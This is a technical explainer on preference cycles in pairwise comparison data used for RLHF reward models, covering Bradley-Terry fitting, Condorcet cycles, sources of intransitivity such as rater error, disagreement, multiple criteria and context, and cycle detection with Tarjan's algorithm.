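# Detecting and repairing preference cycles before fitting a reward model

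## What a preference cycle is and why one score cannot represent it

A preference cycle is a closed loop of pairwise comparisons in which response A beats response B, B beats C, and C beats A. Language model developers collect many pairwise comparisons because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. They use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a single score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), assumes that one number per response can represent the comparisons. If the comparisons contain a cycle, no set of numbers agrees with all of them, and whoever fits the reward model has to decide how to handle the cycle.

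### From comparisons to scores

Usually a person, called a rater, reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. A language model that does the same job is called a judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes several versions of the task. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so the rater had to favor one response. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which response won. The winning response may still be incorrect, since the rater only has to judge it better than the other.

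Other datasets start with a rating of each response on its own, say from 1 to 5, and their makers create comparisons by pairing a highly rated response with a lower-rated one. These comparisons cannot form a cycle if each response has only one rating, because the ratings are already scores that agree with every comparison. Cycles can arise when raters or judges compare responses directly, or when a response has several ratings and different pairs use different ones.

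To get from wins and losses to scores one needs a rule that connects them, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The model sets

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

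The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Equivalently, the log-odds of a win (the logarithm of the win probability divided by the loss probability) equal the difference in scores. Predictions depend only on this difference, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

Fitting means choosing scores that make the observed wins as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that accompanies the textbook, derives the resulting loss for one comparison:

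loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner's score is 2 higher, and 2.13 when it is 2 lower. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, and training adjusts its parameters until the average loss over all comparisons is small. The loss uses the prompt and the two responses, but not who made the comparison or what that rater cared about.

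The scores then guide the language model's training. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics, writes the objective as the average score of the model's responses minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score and β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. A gap between two responses' scores therefore changes how often the model gives one relative to the other. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, with scores computed from the language model's own probabilities, so cycles cause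 the same trouble.

### The preference graph and three kinds of cycle

The preference graph for a prompt has a point for each response and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair. A preference cycle is a closed loop of arrows in this graph. Transitivity rules out such loops, because it requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, links the practice of fitting a single score with a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which derives a utility function from a few axioms about preferences. Transitivity is one of those axioms, and Lambert thinks human preferences satisfy essentially none of them.

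When each pair of responses has at most one winner, the smallest possible cycle has three members and is called a circular triad. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, show that if every pair has a winner, any cycle implies a circular triad. To see why, suppose the shortest cycle has four or more members, with A beating B and the last member, Z, beating A. If Z beats B, leaving out A gives a shorter cycle. If B beats Z, then A, B and Z form a circular triad, which is also shorter. The shortest cycle must therefore have three members. The argument needs the comparison between B and Z, so it can fail where raters never compared some of the pairs.

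"Beats" can mean several things, however, and the meaning of a cycle changes with it.

When each pair of responses has only one judgment, three judgments can form a loop by chance, and Bradley-Terry allows for this. If three responses have equal scores, their three judgments have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are loops. But the model requires a loop to be equally likely in either direction. Hamilton and colleagues state this as the product rule: the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must equal the chance that all three go the other way. Fitting the model even depends on some contradiction among single judgments. If one group of responses has won every comparison against the rest, and each response has its own free score, widening the gap between the groups always improves the fit, so no finite scores fit best.

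A cycle in one rater's repeated choices is different. Suppose she answers the same three questions many times and picks A over B most of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. The slips in single answers have largely averaged out, so the cycle describes her tendencies. Liu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every rater has a strict ranking. They remark that it would be impossible to align a model with a person who has cyclic preferences, even if she were the only rater.

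Pooled majority preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose one third of the raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century voting theorist.

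The kinds of cycle a dataset can reveal depend on how its makers collected it. With one judgment per pair, only cycles of single judgments are visible. With several raters per pair, cycles among majority preferences are visible too. Cycles in one rater's own tendencies are visible only if that rater judged the same pairs more than once, or at least judged many pairs of the same sort. Reward model training pools all the judgments, so the model has to reproduce the majorities and their margins.

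### Scores exist exactly when there is no cycle

A modest requirement for a score is that r(A) exceed r(B) whenever more than half of the judgments favour A over B. This requirement does not constrain the size of the gap or assume Bradley-Terry. Liu and colleagues give a short proof that scores meeting it exist if and only if the majorities contain no Condorcet cycle.

Suppose each response has a score r, the preferred response in every comparison has the higher score, and the preference graph contains a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Then r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) are all positive, and so is their sum. But each score is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is zero. Therefore no such scores exist, and the same argument applies to a cycle of any length.

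If the graph has no cycle, some response must have no arrow pointing to it. If every response had one, we could keep stepping back from each response to one that beats it. Because there are finitely many responses, we would eventually return to one we had already visited, which would make a cycle. We can therefore put an unbeaten response first in a list, delete it from the graph, and repeat with what remains. Every arrow then runs from an earlier place in the list to a later one, so with n responses, scoring the first n, the next n − 1, and so on down to 1 gives every winner a higher score than its loser.

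Liu and colleagues assume that no pair is tied. The sorting argument does not need this assumption if ties don't constrain the scores. If tied responses must have equal scores, there may be no valid scores even without a cycle of arrows. For example, if A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, then A and C must have equal scores, but A must also score higher than C.

The theorem covers every way of assigning one number to each response, so a larger network or more data of the same kind will not help. The remaining options are to change the comparisons, accept scores that contradict some of them, or give up the single score.

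### A balanced cycle looks like indifference

The three groups of raters above provide the simplest example of fitting Bradley-Terry to a cycle. Suppose the raters make 300 judgments on each pair, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A 200 times each. Each response then wins 300 of its 600 comparisons, 200 against the response it usually beats and 100 against the one it usually loses to.

Bradley-Terry gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for each pair, although raters favoured one side two to one in all of them. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a response's score is its actual wins minus its predicted wins. At the maximum the slope is zero, so the best fit predicts the number of wins each response actually had. Equal scores do this because they predict 300 wins out of 600 for every response, which matches the actual count. The maximum is unique apart from a constant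 added to all the scores, so this is the only best fit.

Hamilton and colleagues explain why in general terms. Given how often each pair was compared, the Bradley-Terry fit depends only on each response's total wins. Reversing one win of A over B, one of B over C and one of C over A leaves those totals unchanged, because each response loses one win and gains one. Doing this 100 times reverses the cycle, and doing it 50 times leaves every pair tied at 150 to 150. The fit stays the same in both cases.

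A strong cycle and complete indifference therefore produce the same scores and the same training loss, 0.69 per comparison. No model can do better than that when raters are indifferent, but for the cycle, a model that knew the true win rates would reach 0.64. To tell the two cases apart, one has to check the win rates of the individual pairs. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) points out that Bradley-Terry treats choices near 50–50 as a sign of nearly equal rewards. In the cycle, the scores come out equal even though none of the choices was near 50–50.

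In the formula from the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues, equal scores multiply the probabilities of A, B and C by the same factor, so the 900 judgments leave their proportions in the language model the same as in the reference model. This assumes that raters compare every pair equally often. Unequal counts alone would make the scores differ, an effect that is best discussed with the Hodge decomposition.

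Real reward models compute scores from text and share their parameters across prompts, so they will not match this calculation exactly. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built four datasets of cyclic preferences and trained Bradley-Terry reward models on them. The models predicted the preferred response in 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. The abstract compares this to random guessing, which is accurate for the third dataset but slightly understates the results on the others. Any strict order of three responses in a cycle contradicts at least one of the three preferences, so a single score can predict at most 67% of them correctly if the pairs are equally common.

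### The four-response example

The balanced cycle is too symmetrical to show the differences between methods. The following invented data are less tidy, and the later steps, from counting cycles to fitting a model, use them throughout. Four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, have met in all six pairs:

| Comparison | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 88% | 2 |
| B beats C | 88% | 2 |
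| C beats A | 73% | 1 |
| A beats D | 95% | 3 |
| B beats D | 88% | 2 |
| C beats D | 73% | 1 |

The log-odds are exact and the percentages are rounded. D loses to A, B and C, so it cannot be in a cycle. In the only cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No set of scores agrees with all six majorities. The order A, B, C, D agrees with five of them and contradicts only C's win over A, which is one of the two narrowest.

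Xing shows that Bradley-Terry can reproduce the win rates exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs, so getting the order right is not enough. Log-odds count as negative where the loop goes against an arrow. This is the product rule in logarithms. Around A, B and C, the sum is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. If each pair is judged once, the three judgments are e^5, or about 148, times as likely to form a loop in that direction as in the other. Under Bradley-Terry, the two loops would be equally likely.

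The condition can fail without any cycle of majorities. A beats B, B beats D and A beats D, so the majorities are transitive, but the first two log-odds add up to 4 and the third is 3. A model that matched the first two win rates would put A's chance of beating D at 98% instead of 95%. Scores in the order A, B, D still agree with all three majorities, so the model gets only the size of the preference wrong. Xing finds a cyclic component larger than sampling noise would produce in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two models. That finding concerns sums of log-odds, and such a component can exist where no majorities form a loop.

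## Where cycles come from: raters, contexts and criteria

In the four-response example, C may have beaten A because raters made mistakes, disagreed with one another, or judged that pair by a different standard from the other pairs. The repair depends on the cause, because more judgments will remove a cycle caused by mistakes but only confirm one caused by disagreement. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, cycles usually come from near-ties between answers that differ in style but hardly in substance, subjective tasks with several defensible best answers, and groups of annotators with conflicting preferences. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) names two sources, inconsistent rankings on a single objective and combining several objectives into one judgment. The context in which a rater sees a pair can also cause cycles.

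### Slips and near-ties

Suppose a rater ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, but picks the worse one a fifth of the time in each comparison. Her judgments form a loop if she slips only on A against C, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%. They also form a loop if she slips on the other two pairs but gets A against C right, which adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%. So 16% of her triples would be loops even though her underlying ranking is consistent. Tossing a coin for every pair would give 25%.

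An error rate of one in five is plausible. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to choose between two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, which is what a one-in-five error rate implies (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Agreement was 59% when they had first rated the preferred answer "slightly better" and 74% when they had rated it "much better".

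If a rater has the same error rate on all three pairs, the share of triples that form loops is half the rate at which she contradicts herself. That would mean loops in about 21% of triples of near-ties and 13% of triples of clear preferences. These figures are inferred, since no query in the study had a third response, and the calculation counts a genuine change of mind as an error. They are probably also too high, because a rater should make fewer errors on A and C, which lie further apart than the neighboring pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, a rater who picks the better response 80% of the time on each neighboring pair picks A over C 94% of the time, which lowers the share of loops from 16% to 7.5%.

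Some comparisons give raters no basis for a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, in which one person had given identical content scores at least 15 points apart. They concluded that the rater had no real opinion in 25 cases, and in 14 had formed one on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. Because they selected the cases for inconsistency, the counts help explain why raters are inconsistent but can't be used to estimate how often they are.

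Language-model judges also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates between 4.7% and 15.3% for three judges, about the range that random errors alone could explain.

### Pooling raters who disagree

Repetition does nothing to a Condorcet cycle, because everyone would vote the same way again. The three equal groups of raters from the previous section vote as follows:

| Group's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
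|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

Two rankings are enough to produce such a cycle when different raters judge different pairs. Suppose one rater ranks the responses A, B, C and judges A against B and B against C, while another ranks them C, B, A and judges A against C. The data then contain A over B, B over C and C over A. This cannot happen if every rater judges every pair, because the majority on all three pairs then matches the larger group's ranking. In a dataset with one judgment per pair, two raters who disagree can therefore create a cycle, depending on who judges which pair.

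When everyone does judge every pair, a cycle arises only from certain patterns of disagreement, such as the one in the table, where each response is some group's last choice. If the responses differ only in length, from A the shortest to C the longest, and each rater likes a response less the further it is from their favorite length, nobody ranks B last. Anyone who prefers A to B must then rank the responses A, B, C. If A beats B, these raters are a majority, so A also beats C, which prevents a loop. The same reasoning rules out a loop in the other direction. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked.

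### How often majorities cycle

Liu and colleagues worked out how likely Condorcet cycles are when raters' rankings are random. Three responses have six possible rankings. When they drew the shares of raters holding each ranking at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. For n responses and at least three raters, they prove that the probability of at least one cycle is no lower than

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

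where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on n. As responses multiply, a cycle becomes almost certain.

Both versions of the theorem assume that each rater draws a ranking independently from one common distribution. In the simpler version, all possible rankings are equally likely. The other version lets raters favour some responses. Each response has a positive weight. A rater fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills each later place in the same way from the responses left. The weights must stay between two fixed bounds however many responses there are.

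Three raters who draw rankings uniformly at random produce a cycle on three given responses with probability 12/216, or 1/18. The exponential comes from applying this to many separate groups of three, which a random ranking orders independently. Thirty responses contain ten such groups, so the chance that none of them has a cycle is (17/18)^10, or 56%. For the 100 groups in 300 responses, it is 0.3%. Counting the many triples that span groups lowers the chance of avoiding a cycle further. The running example has only four responses and therefore four triples, so the chance of any cycle is at most 4/18, or 22%.

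This result is about small panels of raters, not clashing values. In the weighted version, the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers A to B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so one score per response perfectly fits the wider population from which the raters are drawn. The cycles appear in the majorities of the few raters who took part, and for any fixed set of unequal weights they become rare as more raters join. They become common as responses are added because more weights fall between the same two bounds, creating near-ties that a small panel settles by chance. Liu and colleagues are right that no reward model can match all the panel's majorities if those raters are the only people whose preferences matter, but if the raters are a sample, most such cycles are sampling error.

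Real opinions also have more structure than random draws, and the best evidence comes from elections. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, analyzed surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which about 424,000 respondents rated parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking and computed the majority preference for every pair. Only one election, Peru's 2011 presidential race, lacked an overall winner because of a cycle, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted respondents to correct for groups of voters the survey had missed. Of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, five (0.06%) were cyclic, a hundredth of the rate in the random draws by Liu and colleagues.

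Barbaro and Kurella also tested the assumption that all rankings are equally likely, which implies that respondents place any given party first, second or last equally often. They rejected this for 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates. Ratings fell as the ideological distance between voter and party grew, so the party in the middle seldom came last. In the 2017 Dutch election, for example, fewer than a fifth of respondents put the centrist D66 last among the three parties in the closest contest, and about four fifths had single-peaked preferences. A strong tendency towards single-peakedness was enough to avoid cycles, even though some respondents' preferences were not single-peaked.

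Older studies of voters also found few cycles. Regenwetter and Grofman (1998), in *Approval voting, Borda winners, and Condorcet winners*, reconstructed voters' preferences in seven elections and found cycles in only one. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* reports that cycles are rare in samples from national election surveys in Germany, France and the United States.

The survey results do not contradict the theorem, which concerns many responses and a fixed number of raters, because the surveys averaged about 1,700 respondents and covered at most nine parties. They show that the theorem's uniform version describes political opinion poorly, and that large groups with correlated views almost never produce cycles over a few options. It is not known whether preferences over chatbot answers fall along one dimension as neatly as political views fall along left and right. They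 might when raters disagree mostly about length or caution. Even then, a prompt with three raters per pair can produce a cycle that would not appear with three hundred.

### One judge that votes like a crowd

A single judge's repeated answers can look like the votes of several raters. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare every pair from sets of 50 items many times, in both orders and with four wordings. The models had to pick the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit. In the car dilemmas, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B selected a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

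If the choices came from one set of scores plus independent noise, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate over C should be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates. Chawla and colleagues found violations too large for sampling noise in nearly all combinations of model and task, and the violations persisted when the wording and order were fixed. This condition is stricter than the absence of cycles. For example, if A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time, the condition is violated but there is no cycle. Their result therefore shows that one set of scores plus independent noise is an inadequate model of the choices, but it doesn't show that cycles are widespread.

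Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture in which the language model draws one of several transitive rankings afresh for each answer. This often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings needed varied with no obvious pattern. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, needed one for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes. The mixture describes how the answers behave, and Chawla and colleagues do not claim that the language model contains separate rankings. Someone cleaning data may therefore find that asking the same judge again makes a cycle clearer instead of removing it.

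### Several criteria in one judgment

The voting table still works if its rows are criteria instead of groups of people. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give a real case from HELM, a benchmark suite that records several measurements for each language model. On questions in formal logic, three models ranked as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
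| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Output length (shorter is better) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three criteria, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Because they were searching for any set that produced a cycle, this figure is not the rate at which cycles occur. They also found that in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject, which makes cycles impossible.

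A rater comparing two answers may have to weigh several criteria at once. Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things that a reward model compresses into one number. Raters can also interpret a single word in the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Three such raters can produce a Condorcet cycle because they apply different criteria, and testing each rater for consistency would not reveal it.

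Using several criteria can cause cycles when a rater compares responses one criterion at a time. If she instead marks each response on every criterion and adds the marks with fixed weights, her preferences follow the totals and cannot cycle. Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) describes a natural way of comparing by criterion. In his example, an employer cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than three points, he chooses the one with the higher score. Otherwise he treats them as equally intelligent and chooses the more experienced.

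The same rule could produce a cycle among chatbot answers. Answer A has two factual errors and is very clear, B has one error and is fairly clear, and C has no errors and is hard to read. The rater thinks accuracy matters most but overlooks a difference of one error. She picks A over B because it is clearer, and B over C for the same reason. The one-error differences she overlooked add up to two errors between A and C, which she does not overlook, so she picks C over A.

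### Tversky's experiment

Tversky wanted to know whether he could make people do this reliably. He used five gambles, each on a card that showed the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
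| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The difference in the chance of winning between neighboring gambles is hard to see on a disc, while the 25-cent difference in prize is obvious. Tversky expected some people to choose by prize when comparing neighbors and by the chance of winning when comparing a with e.

He first invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a screening session. To qualify, a student had to choose the higher prize in at least three of the four neighboring pairs and also choose e over a. The eight who qualified returned once a week for five weeks and judged every pair 20 times in all. He mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers. At the end of a session, they played one of the gambles they had chosen, for real money.

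Six of the eight participants had cyclic preferences, meaning that their majority choices over the 20 repetitions formed a loop. For five of them, Tversky's test rejected transitivity at the 5% level. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but e over a 85%. All the violations went in the predicted direction, whereas random slips would have gone both ways. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their choices had obeyed it.

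Because of the screening, the six out of eight figure does not show how common such people are. Tversky acknowledged this, as he was asking only whether reliable cycles could occur. The cycles also depended on the spacing of the options. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he widened the gaps in probability, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps in prize.

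In a second experiment, he used college applicants instead of gambles and described them by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He told the students that ability should matter most but that the ranks might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen of 36 students passed a similar screening, and he built sets of applicants based on the size of difference each student seemed to ignore. Of their triples, 31% were cyclic, compared with the 20% he would have expected if their preferences were transitive and they sometimes made mistakes. One student, shown his own cycle, thought he had made a mistake, but after hearing the rule he called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

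Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy over this finding to Tversky's statistical analysis. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals is still lacking. Their objection concerns how to test repeated choices, not the logic of the rule.

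Nor do cycles require anyone to ignore information. Tversky also studied raters who weigh every difference. Write u₁(A) for how good A seems on the first criterion, u₂(A) for the second, and so on. The rater prefers A to B when

φ₁(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + φ₂(u₂(A) − u₂(B)) + … > 0,

where each φ is an increasing function that turns a difference into an advantage, or into an equal disadvantage if the difference is reversed. Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, such preferences are sure to be transitive only if every φ is a straight line through zero, so that twice the difference always counts exactly twice as much. With two criteria, both functions must have the same shape apart from a change of unit.

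For example, suppose A scores 3, 2 and 1 on accuracy, clarity and tone, B scores 1, 3 and 2, and C scores 2, 1 and 3. Every total is 6, so a rater who adds up the scores is indifferent. A rater for whom large differences stand out might in effect square each difference, keeping its sign. Comparing A with B, she gets 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 in favor of A. The same calculation favors B over C, and C over A. A rater who only counted the criteria each response wins would get the loop in reverse.

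### Context

The mechanisms described so far can produce cycles even when every comparison takes place under the same conditions. When conditions change from pair to pair, a rater can also produce a cycle despite having a consistent ranking under each set of conditions. Suppose A, B and C are answers to a medical question, ordered from plainest to most technical. A rater ranks them A, B, C for a patient and C, B, A for a doctor. If she imagines a patient when comparing A with B and B with C, but a doctor when comparing A with C, she records A over B, B over C and C over A.

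Users seldom describe themselves in their prompts. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) gives several examples of why this matters, including the doctor, technical questions whose best answer depends on the user's education, and etiquette questions whose best answer depends on where the user lives. The paper links such ambiguity to the low agreement between human annotators, which can fall to about 65%. That is close to the 68% rate at which the returning participants above agreed with themselves. The tasks were different, but the similar rates suggest that disagreement between raters may not always come from a difference in values.

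Wording can have a similar effect. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who gave 100 out of 100 to one request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another that asked for much the same thing in different technical terms. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. They also describe a rater who scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. They suspect that the score depended on whether the rater read the answer as balanced or evasive. Nobody has shown how often these shifts in ratings lead to cycles, but a rater whose judgments shift this way from one pair to the next can produce one.

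The layout of the comparison is part of the context too. If a judge tends to select whichever answer comes first, three answers of about equal quality can form a cycle when the pairs appear as A then B, B then C, and C then A. Swapping the order within each pair reverses the cycle. The display may also affect how people weigh criteria. Tversky thought that people who see options one at a time are more likely to evaluate each as a whole, while a display that goes through the dimensions in turn encourages them to compare point by point. Showing two answers side by side probably encourages some point-by-point comparison, which can produce cycles in a way that evaluating each answer as a whole does not.

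### Which cycles vanish under which test

Each cause implies how a cycle will respond when one factor changes and the others stay fixed. One test is to give the same pairs to the same raters again under the same conditions. Another is to separate the raters and look at one person's judgments on all the pairs in the cycle. Real data mix the causes, so a cycle may weaken under one test without disappearing. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues found that splitting judgments by criterion reduced the cycles of language-model judges but did not eliminate them.

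| Cause | Repeat the comparisons | Separate the raters | Separate the criteria | Fix the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and near-ties | Vanishes, unless the responses are exactly tied | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Raters with different rankings | Stays | Vanishes | Vanishes if the raters agree on each criterion | Stays |
| One judge alternating between rankings | Stays | Stays | Vanishes if each ranking follows one criterion | Stays |
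| Criterion-by-criterion comparison | Stays | Stays | Vanishes | Stays |
| Context that differs between pairs | Stays | Stays | Vanishes if the context only changes which criterion counts | Vanishes |

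## Finding and counting cycles in comparison data

Each of these tests starts from a known cycle, and many preference datasets cannot contain one, whatever the raters thought.

### Which datasets can show a cycle

A prompt's comparisons can contain a cycle only if the prompt has at least three responses and the comparisons among them can form a loop. Several common designs don't meet both conditions.

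| Collection design | Examples | Can one prompt show a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of responses per prompt | Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Nvidia's HelpSteer3 | No |
| Every response against one fixed baseline | AlpacaEval | No |
| One chosen response against several rejected ones | RewardBench 2 | No |
| One score per response | UltraFeedback, SummEval | No |
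| A ranking of all the responses | OpenAI's InstructGPT data | Only among the majorities of several rankings |
| Three or more responses compared pair by pair | The judge studies below | Yes |

AlpacaEval is a benchmark whose judge compares every model's answer with GPT-4-Turbo's. RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, labels one response per prompt as chosen and three as rejected. In both, every comparison for a given prompt includes the same response, so the comparisons can't form a cycle. But a fixed baseline only hides inconsistency. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

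Comparisons derived from one ranking or one set of scores cannot form a cycle. The raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, none of which can conflict with the others. Annotation software can also prevent cycles. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, suggests that once an annotator has preferred A to B and B to C, the program could infer A over C and skip the question. This saves work, but when the collection method rules out cycles, their absence is not evidence that the annotators were consistent.

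Data with one pair per prompt can still show cycles among the models that wrote the responses. Votes on many prompts combine into a graph with models as points and arrows between them, as in the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analyzed. A cycle in this graph concerns average performance and need not occur on any single prompt.

Finding cycles in a dataset with only one compared pair per prompt requires collecting more comparisons. One way is to sample prompts, add responses until each prompt has four, and ask raters to compare all six pairs. If 5% of prompts have cycles, which is about the rate for recent judges, a sample of 200 prompts would include about ten with cycles.

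### Building the graph

The first step is to reduce the judgments on each pair to one result. With several raters, the result is the majority judgment. A language-model judge should see each pair in both orders, and *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) averages the two win probabilities. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of winning when A comes first but 30% when B comes first, the average is 60% and the arrow runs from A to B.

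Ties also need a rule. The simplest is to draw no arrow, as *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does when a judge declares a tie. Xu and colleagues treat any win probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) treats a pair as tied if the judge changes its verdict when the pair's order is reversed.

Ties can also break transitivity without forming a preference cycle. For example, A may beat B and B may beat C while A ties with C, or A may tie with B and B with C while A beats C. Brocai and Becker defend the second pattern as reasonable, since each neighboring pair can be too close to call while A and C are far enough apart to distinguish. It is best to count both patterns separately from cycles.

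The measured rate of inconsistency depends heavily on whether we count only loops or every outcome that doesn't fit a ranking. When ties are possible, three comparisons have 27 possible outcomes, and Amidei counts 13 that fit a ranking. Of the other 14, only two are loops. A judge that chose win, loss or tie at random would produce loops in 7% of triples and outcomes that don't fit a ranking in 52%. Without ties, both figures would be 25%.

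### Finding cycles with Tarjan's algorithm

A strongly connected component is a set of responses in which a path of arrows leads from each member to every other. A preference graph contains a cycle exactly when some component has more than one member. Robert Tarjan's algorithm of 1972 finds all the components in a single pass, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of responses and arrows. It works as follows:

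1. Start at any unvisited response, give it the next number, and add it to the top of a stack.
2. Follow its arrows one at a time. If an arrow leads to an unvisited response, deal with that response completely before returning to the next arrow.
3. Keep a "low value" for each response, which starts as its own number. Lower it to the number of any response still on the stack that one of its arrows points to, and to the low value of any response first visited from it.
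4. When a response has no arrows left to follow, compare its low value with its own number. If they are equal, take that response and everything above it off the stack. They form one component.

In the four-response example, the arrows run from A to B and D, from B to C and D, and from C to A and D. Starting at A, the algorithm numbers A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3. C has an arrow to A, which is still on the stack, so C's low value becomes 1. C's other arrow leads to D, which gets number 4. D has no outgoing arrows, so its low value stays at 4 and it leaves the stack as its own component. The algorithm then returns to B, whose low value drops to 1 to match C's. At A, the low value equals A's number, so A, B and C leave the stack together. This component has three members, so the graph has a cycle.

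The components also show which arrows lie on cycles, namely those that join two items in the same component. In the example, only the order of A, B and C is in dispute. The algorithm cannot determine whether any of the three arrows between them is mistaken, or which one.

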